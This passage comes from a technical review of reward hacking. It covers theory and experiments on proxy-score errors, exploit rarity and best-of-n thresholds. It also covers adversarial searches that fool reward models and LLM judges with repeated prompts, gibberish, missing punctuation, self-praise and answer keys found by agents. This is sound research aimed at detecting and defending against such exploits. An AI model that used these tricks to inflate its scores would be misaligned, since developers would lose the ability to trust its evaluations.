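Here $\pi_t(y)$ is the answer's current probability and $\bar r_t$ is the model's current average proxy score. An answer becomes more probable if it scores above that average, and its probability grows faster the higher it already is. Shang and colleagues use this rule to sort scoring errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones. In the table, the best answer has the highest target value, and a mediocre answer is better than the model's starting average but worse than the best.

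| Effect | Scoring error | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad answer scores higher than the best answer | Training has enough time to reach the bad answer |
| Harmful | A bad answer scores above the starting average but below the best answer | The bad answer starts out more probable than the best answer |
| Benign | An answer's wrong score is below the starting average | The answer is not the best one, and high-scoring answers do not closely resemble it |
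| Benign | An improbable answer gets a wrong score | Its starting probability is small enough for the length of training |
| Beneficial | A mediocre answer gets too low a score | It starts out more probable than the best answer |

Surprisingly, a scoring error can help training. Suppose the best answer has a probability of 0.001 and a score of 1, a mediocre answer has a probability of 0.1 and a score of 0.8, and all other answers score −1. The average score is then about −0.82. The mediocre answer's probability initially grows 89 times as fast as the best answer's, because the mediocre answer is 100 times as common. Once the mediocre answer dominates, the average is close to 0.8. The best answer then gains probability very slowly, because it is still rare and scores only about 0.2 above the average. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall at this point for an arbitrarily long time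 if the best answer is rare enough. An evaluator that wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1 would avoid the delay.

In the second harmful case, training gets stuck in the same trap, but on a bad answer. By the same reasoning, a common, mild exploit could delay training in reaching a rarer, worse one.

Shang and colleagues found a similar trap when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to satisfy two constraints in each answer. If one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each could leave the model satisfying only the easier one, while giving a point only for satisfying both could teach it both. In some cases, however, half points worked and the stricter rule failed.

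### Whether rarity makes an exploit harmless

The second benign case bears directly on rare exploits. Suppose the proxy and the target differ only on a set $Z$ of answers, and by at most $\Delta$. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the proxy and training on the target give nearly the same model up to time $T$, with a total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon$, provided that

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(Z) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}.$$

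The constant $B$ is the length of the longest vector representing an answer in the mathematical model. With $B = 1$, $\Delta = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the guarantee requires the set's probability to be at most $4.5 \times 10^{-7}$ for $T = 1$ and $2 \times 10^{-11}$ for $T = 2$. These units of time do not correspond to a particular number of training steps, but the requirement gets exponentially harder to meet as training continues.

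The same analysis suggests a limit on how long rarity can keep training from reaching an exploit. If no mediocre answer gets in the way, the time to reach the best answer grows at most in proportion to one over its starting probability. The updates depend only on proxy scores, so the same limit would apply to an exploit with the highest proxy score. A rare exploit can also become more likely sooner because it resembles common answers that score well. For example, if training rewards a confident tone, confident answers with invented citations may become more common before the model has received any reward for the citations themselves.

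*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by the hosted model training company Prime Intellect, reports a small test of how much rarity delays an exploit. The company asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. In separate runs of 100 steps, the company measured when half the answers contained the word.

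| Rewarded word | Share of answers before training | Steps until half the answers contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

The results support the claim that rarity delayed these exploits without preventing them, which is weaker than Prime Intellect's conclusion that no level of rarity is safe. The starting shares are consistent with counts out of 640 answers. If so, "Tuesday" appeared only once, and the differences between the three rarest words may be partly chance. Even the rarest word was common enough to appear many times in a run. With 128 answers per step, a run produces 12,800 answers, and about 20 of them should include "Tuesday" even if training changed nothing. An exploit with a probability of 0.0001 would appear once or twice, and one with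 a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly not appear.

The delay also depends on what else the model can learn. In another set of runs, the model wrote short texts that had to meet formal requirements, and the secret word was "silver". Half the answers contained the word after 77 steps when the model could steadily improve at seven requirements, but after only 38 steps when it earned nothing for the task unless it met every requirement, which it almost never did. According to Prime Intellect, the secret reward determines most of each update when the intended task gives little usable signal.

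Shang and colleagues also tested whether their categories help to choose a reward model. They trained four language models against each of 13 reward models and used another reward model for the gold scores. They then compared ordinary accuracy with a version that ignored a reversed pair if its worse answer scored below the language model's average. This version usually predicted the gain in gold score better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to errors on improbable answers did not consistently help, so the experiment gives no practical reason to discount them.

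### When more draws start to hurt

For best-of-n, one can calculate the point at which further optimisation lowers the target score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, replace each proxy score with its percentile $u$ among the reference model's answers, from 0 to 1. If no two answers tie, the winner of $n$ draws has percentile $u$ with density $n u^{n-1}$. Let $g(u)$ be the target value of answers at percentile $u$. The average target value of the winner is then

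$$G(n) = \int_0^1 g(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du,$$

and it stops rising where its derivative is zero:

$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\, u^{n-1}\, du = 0.$$

Khalaf and colleagues call this value of $n$ the hacking threshold if the average falls beyond it.

Take the exploit pattern with probability 0.0001 again. Suppose that it fills the top 0.01% of the score range and has a target value of 0, while every other answer has a target value equal to its percentile. The formula then gives $G(n) = \frac{n}{n+1} \times 0.9999^{\,n+1}$:

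| Draws | Chance that an exploit wins | Average target value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

Performance peaks at about 100 draws. By then an extra draw improves the winner by only about $1/n^2$, or 0.0001, which no longer outweighs the added risk of drawing the exploit. In this example the number of draws at the peak is close to one over the square root of the exploit's probability, so performance starts to fall long before exploits become common among the winners.

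Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four ways the average target value can change as $n$ grows: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. For large $n$ only the highest-scoring answers matter, so the average eventually falls if target value decreases as the score increases among those answers.

Their proof that the average can change direction at most once, whatever the target, fails because it applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with $n$. Suppose the lowest-scoring half of the answers have a target value of 5, the next 49% a value of 9, the next 0.99% a value of 0, and the top 0.01% a value of 10. The average is 6.9 for one draw, 8.1 for 10 draws, about 1 for 1,000 and 10 for 100,000. The claim holds if $g$ itself has a single peak or a single trough. Otherwise, a developer who stops at the first decline could miss a later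 improvement, though reaching it may take an impractical number of draws.

The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design, with reward models of 44 million parameters as proxies and up to 12,600 answers to each prompt. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell. In others the proxy conflicted with the gold score from the start, so it was best not to optimise at all. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm finds the threshold beyond which more optimisation lowers the gold score, but it needs a sample of answers with both proxy and gold scores, because the threshold cannot be found from proxy scores alone.

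### Where the flaw lies

Developers can also optimise a system by revising its prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares this with weight training and best-of-n selection. The paper offers a theoretical framework and no new experiments on language models. Wahi distinguishes the models a method could produce from those its search is likely to find, and argues that neither the kind of method nor the distance it moves a model determines how badly the model exploits an evaluator.

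A larger KL divergence from the original distribution doesn't always make an exploit more common. For example, an evaluator might overrate one of three equally likely answers by a point. A method that changes the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15%, with the overrated answer at 15%, has a divergence of 0.28 but makes the exploit less common, while one that raises the overrated answer to 40% can have a divergence of only 0.013.

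Wahi's main example has five answers, which the reference model gives 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5% of the time, with target values of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Evaluator A overrates the two rarest answers. Evaluator B overrates the most common one, which is worthless. The exact KL-penalised optimum stands in for weight training, with the penalty weakened to $\beta = 0.05$. Selection uses up to 4,096 draws. For prompt revision, Wahi uses a formula that can shift probability along only one fixed direction, and only up to a limit. The average target value starts at 0.31 and changes as follows:

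| Method | Evaluator A: highest value reached | Evaluator A: final value | Evaluator B: final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompt revision | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

When the flaw affects rare answers, all three methods improve the target first, and strong selection then loses the most. All three end far below the starting value if the flaw affects the most common answer, and the exploit can then be found without a search. Prompt revision looks safe with evaluator A only because Wahi limited it. Without the limit, it too would end up giving the rarest answer almost every time. As Wahi says, the formula does not model how real prompts behave.

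Prompt revision in real systems can reach an exploit in one step, because one instruction changes the answers to every task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that reviewed contracts and other documents. One language model repeatedly rewrote the reviewing model's prompt, and another, the judge, checked whether the reviewing model's explanations agreed with those of human reviewers. One revision added a stock opening, full of terms that the judge favoured, to every explanation. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

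This is a clear case of an exploit raising the score without improving the work, but it doesn't show how often prompt revision does this. Wahi's results are from single runs on sets of 9 to 100 cases, and the two percentages could come from counts as small as 3 out of 13 and 4 out of 5.

Limiting the length of a revision would not necessarily have prevented the problem, because a one-line instruction can change a model's behaviour completely and a long addition may change it very little. A length limit therefore offers different protection from a KL penalty, which limits the change in behaviour itself.

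The exploits that optimisation can reach also depend on what agents can access. In another of Wahi's cases, agents with access to files found stored answer keys and passed all 47 tests in a set of contract tasks. Without tools or the stored files, the same system passed 68.1% of them. Agents without that access could not have used the exploit, however they had been optimised.

Few studies compare methods directly. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), reinforcement learning rediscovered more known loopholes in regulations than the other search methods tested. Wahi warns against using such results to rank methods in general, because the methods may also differ in the feedback they receive and in how efficiently they search.

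### Estimating an exploit's probability before it appears

All these calculations need the exploit's reference probability, and sampling cannot measure it when the exploit is too rare to appear. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate it by importance sampling. The method draws from a different distribution, in which the rare event is common, and then corrects for having done so. EleutherAI applied it to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It supplied the first words of a line of reasoning, called a prefix, and let the model under study continue. With $m$ prefixes $z_i$ drawn from a distribution $q$, the estimate for one problem is

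$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(z_i)}{q(z_i)},$$

where $E_i$ is 1 if the completed answer is an exploit and 0 otherwise, and $p(z_i)$ is the probability that the model would have written that prefix unprompted. An exploit that follows a very unnatural prefix therefore adds almost nothing to the estimate.

It is hard to find prefixes that lead to exploits and that the model might plausibly write. EleutherAI trained a copy of the model, GPT-OSS-20b, on exploit solutions without reasoning. When this "donor" then wrote out its reasoning, the reasoning often led to exploits but still resembled the original model's style. The first five words of this reasoning led to an exploit 4.1% of the time and had an average log-probability of −15.8 under the original model, compared with 0.5% and −28.8 for prefixes written by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

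The test used programming problems with deliberately flawed checkers, such as one that skipped its tests if a certain phrase appeared in the code. Each problem included a hint about the flaw. EleutherAI trained the model to imitate 14 types of exploit and measured whether it began to use 10 other types. EleutherAI compared the estimates with direct counts from 64 attempts per problem at the first five checkpoints (saved versions of the model).

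| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

EleutherAI says the early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude, and the rates for the first three checkpoints imply factors of about 60 to 100,000. Underestimates this large could lead people to dismiss a real risk. Over a million answers, the first estimate implies 0.003 exploits, while the measured rate implies 290. Some later estimates exceed 100%, which is impossible for a probability, because a few heavily weighted samples can strongly affect the average.

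The early estimates were too low largely because the donor's prefixes described deliberate exploitation, while most early exploits looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 exploits followed reasoning with no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". The model had reasoned normally and happened to write code that the flawed checker accepted. By checkpoint 44, the share of exploits without such words had fallen to 16.7% of 192.

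The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which exploit types would later exceed a rate of 10%. It scored these predictions by the probability that a type that later exceeded 10% had a steeper slope than one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.50. The slopes scored 0.90 at the first cutoff and 1.00 at the second. With prefixes from a donor in a different model family, the scores were 0.63 and 0.82, and with Claude's prefixes they were 0.27 and 0.52.

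That perfect score comes from only 16 cases, and the task was easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from control training on unrelated material, so the method mostly had to distinguish models trained on exploits from models that were not. EleutherAI also used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, where exploits would have to emerge from the reward. Because the donor learns from examples of exploits, the method can miss types that nobody thought to include.

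## Searching for single answers that fool an evaluator

Developers can look for exploits before training a model by attacking the evaluator directly. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes the model being trained as an adversary of its reward model, so an attack shows in advance what optimisation might do. The attack's success is also easy to check, because it succeeds if a text known to be worse outscores one known to be better.

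Methods differ in how freely they can change the text:

| Method | Access needed | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the highest-scoring samples | Scores, and a model to sample from | Exploits that the model already writes fairly often |
| Editing answers without changing their meaning | Scores, and pairs in which the better answer is known | Errors about wording or format that somebody thought to test |
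| Choosing each token by its effect on the score | Scores for unfinished answers, and the writing model's token probabilities | Mostly readable exploits, close to what the writing model might say |
| Training a model to attack | Very many scores, and usually a second evaluator | Exploits that nobody specified in advance, mostly in ordinary language |
| Searching over arbitrary tokens | Very many scores, or the evaluator's parameters | Any string, including gibberish |

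### Reading and editing answers

The simplest search is to sample 1,000 answers to a prompt and read the ten with the highest scores. Like best-of-n, this will usually miss an exploit much rarer than one answer in 1,000. Whoever reads the answers also has to recognise the exploit, which is easy for gibberish but not for an invented citation.

First training a model against the evaluator for too long can make exploits more common. Bukharin and colleagues used this method as a baseline for their own attack. On the training prompts, only 2.85% of the overtrained model's answers met the strict test. In attacks on three public reward models, human annotators judged 18% to 24% of such answers successful.

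Editing starts from answers whose quality is already known. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, took prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs a better and a worse answer to each prompt, and applied 28 kinds of edit that should not change which answer is better. Some add quotation marks, typos or spaces around punctuation, and others paraphrase the text. Because an edit can make an answer slightly worse, they checked the order of the two scores rather than their size.

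The clearest result comes from the math problems in RewardBench, where correct answers always put the result in a formatted box and wrong ones always put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%, so the format alone decided which answer scored higher on at least a fifth of the problems. A model under training sets the format of its own answers, so it could use format to raise its score.

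Some of the other failures are not exploits. One edit copies the better answer into the prompt with an instruction to ignore it, and another puts the prompt into a simple cipher. A reward model that fails these tests is fragile, but a model under training can't exploit the weakness because it doesn't write the prompt. It could, however, learn to exploit the weakness tested by a third edit, which adds the comment "# good" to every line of the worse program and "# bad" to every line of the better one.

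All ten evaluators in the study, including three language models acting as judges, lost accuracy and in many cases did worse than chance. Among the seven conventional reward models, the one that was most accurate on the original benchmark no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 edits. A high rank on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is hard to fool. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies the same edits to reward models built from Gemma and Qwen language models and also reports large drops in accuracy after minor changes.

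Wu and colleagues designed the edits by hand, without tuning them to any evaluator, and expect targeted attacks to do more damage. But automatic editing does not always work better. Human annotators judged that TextFooler, which keeps the synonyms that raise the score most, succeeded 13% to 20% of the time against the three public reward models. Bukharin and colleagues also tried rewriting answers in styles such as Shakespearean English and biblical prose, but this never worked in the test with an artificial gold model. They suggest that small changes of wording rarely make the trained and gold models disagree.

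Edited answers can also serve as training data. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with a penalty on the squared difference between its scores for an answer and for a paraphrase of it. On general chat prompts, the edits lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy from 93.6% to 78.3%, but lowered the new model's only from 90.5% to 82.6%. The training also helped with edits other than paraphrasing.

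On safety prompts, the drop also shrank, from 9.2 to 5.8 percentage points, but only because the new model was less accurate on the unedited prompts. On the edited ones, its accuracy was 73.1%, against 75.3% for the ordinary model. A small drop in accuracy can therefore make a reward model look better than it is.

### Guiding a model token by token

Instead of editing a finished answer, one can steer the writing itself. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for bad answers with high scores by starting from a model that tends to write bad answers. They train this model on comparison data with the preferences reversed. At each step it proposes its $k$ most probable next tokens, and the method picks the token $t$ that maximises

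$$r(x, y_{<i}\,t) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{bad}}(t \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the text so far, and $\alpha$ sets how much the token's probability counts. Suppose one candidate token has a probability of 0.5 and would bring the score to 1.0, while another has a probability of 0.1 and would bring it to 1.9. With $\alpha = 0.5$, their totals are 0.65 and 0.75, so the method picks the less probable token. With $\alpha = 1$, the totals are 0.31 and −0.40, so it picks the more probable one.

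The method has to score unfinished answers, although reward models are trained on complete ones. Pathmanathan and Huang accept these scores as approximations, because estimating the final score would require completing the answer many times for every candidate token.

They also search in the opposite direction, using a well-behaved model to find good answers that score low. These answers show where the reward model would steer training away from good behaviour, though they aren't exploits. The printed formula for this version adds the log-probability to a quantity the method minimises, which would favour improbable tokens. This is presumably a sign error, since the term's stated purpose is to keep the text fluent.

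Pathmanathan and Huang tested their search on reward models with 7 billion parameters, using two datasets about harmful requests. They compared it with making random changes and with asking a language model to vary particular attributes of an answer. Their search was better at finding good answers that the reward models underrated. The simpler methods also found overrated bad answers, the kind that matters for exploits, and the search did only about as well as they did.

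When the search could choose from $k = 10$ or more tokens instead of 5, it found more overrated answers, but they were less readable. Pathmanathan and Huang kept $k$ at 5 to avoid training on meaningless text.

To repair the reward model, they took the 5% of training pairs that it ranked most confidently, reasoning that such pairs influence training most. They generated a variant of each answer and planned to keep only variants that reversed the original ranking. The larger datasets contain almost exactly two new pairs for every selected pair, so either the filter rejected nothing or they generated variants until they had enough.

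After retraining from scratch, the reward model was less affected on average by added length, repetition and misspellings, though it did slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Training the existing reward model further on the new pairs instead reduced accuracy on the second dataset to about 52%, hardly better than guessing.

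### Training a model to attack: Adv-RM

Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, lets a language model learn by trial and error which answers fool the evaluator. It uses the target reward model's score, $r_1$, and a second reward model's score, $r_2$, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Disagreement alone would also reward good answers that both models score highly but not equally, so Adv-RM rewards low values of $r_2$ much more than high values of $r_1$:

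$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x), \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the reference model's answers to the prompt. The constant $C$ makes every answer below the threshold worth less than any answer above it. (They list it as −25, but the formula needs a positive number.) With $\lambda = 10$, $C = 25$ and a threshold of 0, four invented answers would earn the following rewards:

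| Answer | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Attack reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, and both models score it highly | 1.5 | 1.2 | −10.5 |
| Bad, but the target overrates it | 0.5 | −2.0 | 20.5 |
| Bad, and both models score it low | −0.5 | −2.5 | −25.5 |
| Bad, but both models overrate it | 1.5 | 1.5 | −13.5 |

The attack model started as the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and was trained by reinforcement learning, writing four answers to each prompt at every step. The method collects the attack model's answers throughout training and keeps only those that meet two conditions. An answer must still score above the threshold, and its measure of disagreement must be more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the reference model's answers.

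Adv-RM needs only the evaluator's scores, not access to its parameters. It also doesn't need a person to suggest what the exploits might look like.

In the experiment with an artificial gold model, 92.91% of the attack model's answers to the training prompts met the strict test, compared with 2.85% for overtraining. The overtrained model was rewarded only for a high score, while the attack model was also rewarded for answers that a second evaluator rated as bad, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary training would find exploits at the same rate if it ran for longer.

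Without the filter, 73.27% of the answers met the strict test. Giving the two reward models equal weight lowered the rate to about 16%, and removing the threshold lowered it to zero. The threshold is essential because, without it, the formula would give 27 to an obviously bad answer that scored −3 with both reward models, more than it gives the exploit in the table.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three public reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. These are the attacks that different judges confirmed:

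| Target | Pattern found | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer | 83.01% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | No punctuation | 78.85% | 76% | 82% |

Llama 405B's 24% may be partly due to how the researchers counted successes. They showed each pair to the language model judges in both orders and counted an attack as successful only if the judge preferred the other answer both times. A judge that overlooks a nonsensical passage in a long text might favour whichever answer comes first, and the attack would then count as a failure. This rule can't fully explain the result, because the same judge confirmed most of the attacks on the other two models.

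The patterns also differ in how much harm they would do. An answer that only repeats the prompt is useless, but one without punctuation may still contain everything the reader needs. Human annotators preferred the alternative in about four out of five cases, but these preferences don't measure how much better it was.

### Attacks that only one evaluator misses

An attack that works on one reward model may not work on another. Bukharin and colleagues found only weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. Each evaluator therefore needs its own search, even when attacks on other reward models have been published.

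The design of the search partly explains this. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked the Skywork model and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model, they used the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model as the second evaluator. The search favoured answers that this second evaluator scored low, so those attacks were bound to fail against it. The attack on the 70-billion-parameter model used a different, in-house reward model as its second evaluator, so its failure to transfer to the 340-billion-parameter model is better evidence that the two Nemotron models have different weaknesses.

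The method misses mistakes that both reward models make. In the table of invented answers, the bad answer that fools both reward models gets an even lower reward than the good one, so training steers the attack model away from it. For example, if both reward models learned from comparisons in which people favoured a confident tone, the search would avoid confident errors.

A second evaluator that looks up citations would reduce the blind spot, but someone must first suspect that citations are a problem, so the search loses some of the advantage of being automatic.

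### Retraining on the attacks

Bukharin and colleagues add the answers found by their attack to the reward model's training data. They pair each one with an answer from the reference model that scores above average for the same prompt, and label the attack's answer as worse. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer works.

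No person checks these labels. Human annotators did not confirm about a fifth of the attacks on the 340-billion-parameter model, so similar attacks would bring some wrong or doubtful labels into the training data. Using many more than 1,000 attacks made the models trained on the resulting reward model worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the attacks being too similar to one another.

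With the retrained reward model, a language model could keep improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. The best quality it reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit is that training for too long does less damage. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

Ordinary training of a reward model and a language model took 224 hours of computing time on A100 graphics processors. Two rounds of Adv-RM raised the total to 672 hours. Training one attack model took 192 of those hours, as much as training the language model. A developer who only wants to find exploits could therefore run a single search in less computing time than ordinary training takes.

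Exploits may remain even after an attack stops working. Each round starts from the same chat model and searches in the same way, so the search may keep missing the same exploits. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* finds that existing forms of adversarial training often fail to protect language models against other kinds of attack. A better check would be to attack the retrained reward model with a method not used in its training, such as hand-written edits or guided decoding.

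The same approach may also work for evaluators that check reasoning one step at a time. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* trains such a checker against an opponent, because one trained on a fixed set of mistakes tends to miss new or subtler ones.

### Scoring every possible token

When answers are very short, a search can test all of them. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten public reward models to score every single-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including fragments of words and code. The search therefore included every possible one-token exploit for that prompt, but its results may not hold for other prompts or longer answers.

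Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different results. One ranked "LOVE" first and the obscure word "sonder" highly, while the other scored "freedom" higher. The first gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words about violence, and the second mainly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, which Christian and colleagues think may be a side effect of training reward models to avoid harmful text.

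Few of these top answers are exploits, because the question has no correct answer for them to outrank. For an independent standard, Christian and colleagues used a ranking from a website where more than 12,000 people had compared about 7,500 things, people and ideas. The reward models' rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the human ranking and 0.55 with one another. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher. The website's users aren't a representative sample, so smaller differences may reflect who the users are as much as how the reward models behave.

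Most of the reward models also gave higher scores to more common words. Positive words tend to be common, which could have explained this preference, but some of it remained after Christian and colleagues allowed for that. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the effect was statistically significant in eight of the ten models. If reward models overrate common words, the error favours answers that a reference model already gives often.

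A complete search is feasible only for one-token answers, because the number of possible answers grows too fast with length. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that starts from an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the reward model's gradients to choose promising swaps. Gradients measure how small changes to the input would affect the score, and calculating them requires access to the model's parameters.

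On the "greatest thing" question, the best three-token answer scored 9.4 with the smallest reward model, about twice the score of the best single token. The answer was the word "LIFE" with some formatting marks. Longer results were often ungrammatical. One, for the worst thing ever, ended with "This famous response WINS!" This resembles the self-praise that fooled the judge in *OPD Before RL*, although here the search produced it without starting from a model's ordinary answers.

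### High scores for gibberish

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* searches for meaningless text. It trains an attack model by reinforcement learning, without requiring the output to be readable. The search uses no KL penalty and needs only the target reward model's scores, not access to its parameters or a second evaluator.

The main target was the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers compared eight attack strings with one answer from GPT-5:

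| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | not applicable |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Attack, first version | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Attack, second version | 43.78 | 100% |

Both versions also beat GPT-5's answers more than 90% of the time with a reward model built from a different language model. The idea that reward models overrate unfamiliar text does not fully explain these results, because random strings are about as unfamiliar as text can be, and the reward model rightly scored them low. The second version of the attack also succeeded only about 1% of the time before training. The high scores came from a search that found particular strings.

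Adv-RM's attack model has to generate ordinary language, so its answers stay mostly readable. The gibberish attack drops this constraint and reaches much higher scores. Because it needs no second evaluator, it can also find mistakes that Adv-RM misses when both of its evaluators make them. It can do without a second evaluator only because its strings are obviously worthless. If the search returned fluent, high-scoring answers, someone would still have to find out which of them were bad.

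### Whether gibberish that no model would write matters

Strange text that fools a reward model may hardly matter for training. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that the reward model will not lead a language model to such text if the original model doesn't write it, because best-of-n and a KL penalty both tie the result to the original model.

A rough calculation supports them for long gibberish. The second version of the attack outscored GPT-5's answers by about 26 points on average. If a reference model gave 2,048 tokens the same probability as random draws from a vocabulary of 128,000, the string's log-probability would be about −24,000. At the KL-penalised optimum, a 26-point lead could offset this only if $\beta$ were about 0.001 or less. The real obstacle is smaller, because repetitive strings are more probable than this and many strings may share the same flaw, but it is still very large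 for any ordinary penalty.

The gibberish attack used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but it does not refute this argument because its setup made meaningless text easy to reach. To produce such text, an ordinary language model would have to learn to stop writing sentences. The experiment shows that these exploits exist, but it does not show that normal training would find them.

The argument is weaker for exploits that contain only a little gibberish. Adv-RM's attack model wrote, as ordinary output, answers that the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model scored highly despite a nonsensical passage in the middle. Exploits can also be much simpler. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* cites earlier work in which adding the word "Solution", or even just a colon, could earn a high grade from a language model judge regardless of the answer's quality. Any language model could easily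 produce such an exploit.

Gibberish also matters wherever an evaluator scores text from outsiders. A developer may use a reward model to rank or filter documents, and search engines use similar models to decide which passages to show. Someone who wants a high ranking can submit any string, so gibberish's low probability under a reference model offers no protection.

Readable exploits therefore deserve attention first when a developer trains a model with a KL penalty. Pure gibberish is an immediate problem for a developer who ranks other people's text, though a simple check for readable language should catch most of it. That check could miss a short nonsensical passage in a long answer because the surrounding text would look normal.

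## Naming exploit patterns and testing them

A search for single answers that fool an evaluator produces a list of examples. Suppose ten high-scoring answers to questions about the news all quote officials who never said those words. These examples don't establish that the evaluator rewards invented quotations, because the ten answers may also be longer and more confident than most, and the low-scoring answers may contain just as many invented quotations.

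A general claim that a pattern exploits an evaluator needs a feature that other people can recognise in new answers and a stated range of prompts. It also needs evidence that the feature itself raises the score without making the answers better.

### Why correlation is not enough

The simplest evidence comes from comparing the average scores of answers with and without the feature, but this can mislead if the feature tends to appear with something else that affects the score. Suppose detailed answers average 4 points and brief ones 2, and an invented quotation has no effect on the score. If 80% of the answers with an invented quotation are detailed, but only 20% of the others are, the two groups average 3.6 and 2.4, so the quotation appears to add 1.2 points. Even if the quotation lowered the score by half a point, it would still appear to add 0.7.

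Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, found features that correlated with the correct answer but did not affect a model's predictions. They studied two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which had learned to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". Neither model relied on this pattern. In film reviews, the researchers tested 13 verbal features that correlated strongly with the reviewer's verdict. Removing a feature while preserving the verdict never changed BERT's predictions significantly.

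### Comparing two versions of the same answer

The usual remedy is to compare two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, only in the feature. This is a counterfactual pair. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use such pairs to measure how strongly a reward model favours a feature $A$:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[r(x, y_i^{A=1}) - r(x, y_i^{A=0})\big].$$

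Here $y_i^{A=1}$ is the version of answer $i$ with the feature, and $y_i^{A=0}$ is the version without it.

A positive effect on the score is not a fault in itself, because a reward model is supposed to favour features such as correctness. The second measure is therefore the preference of an independent judge:

$$J(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[j(x, y_i^{A=1}, y_i^{A=0})\big].$$

The function $j$ is 1 if the judge prefers the version with the feature, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise, so $J(A)$ is the feature's win rate. Wang and colleagues count a feature as a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$. Their judge was the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

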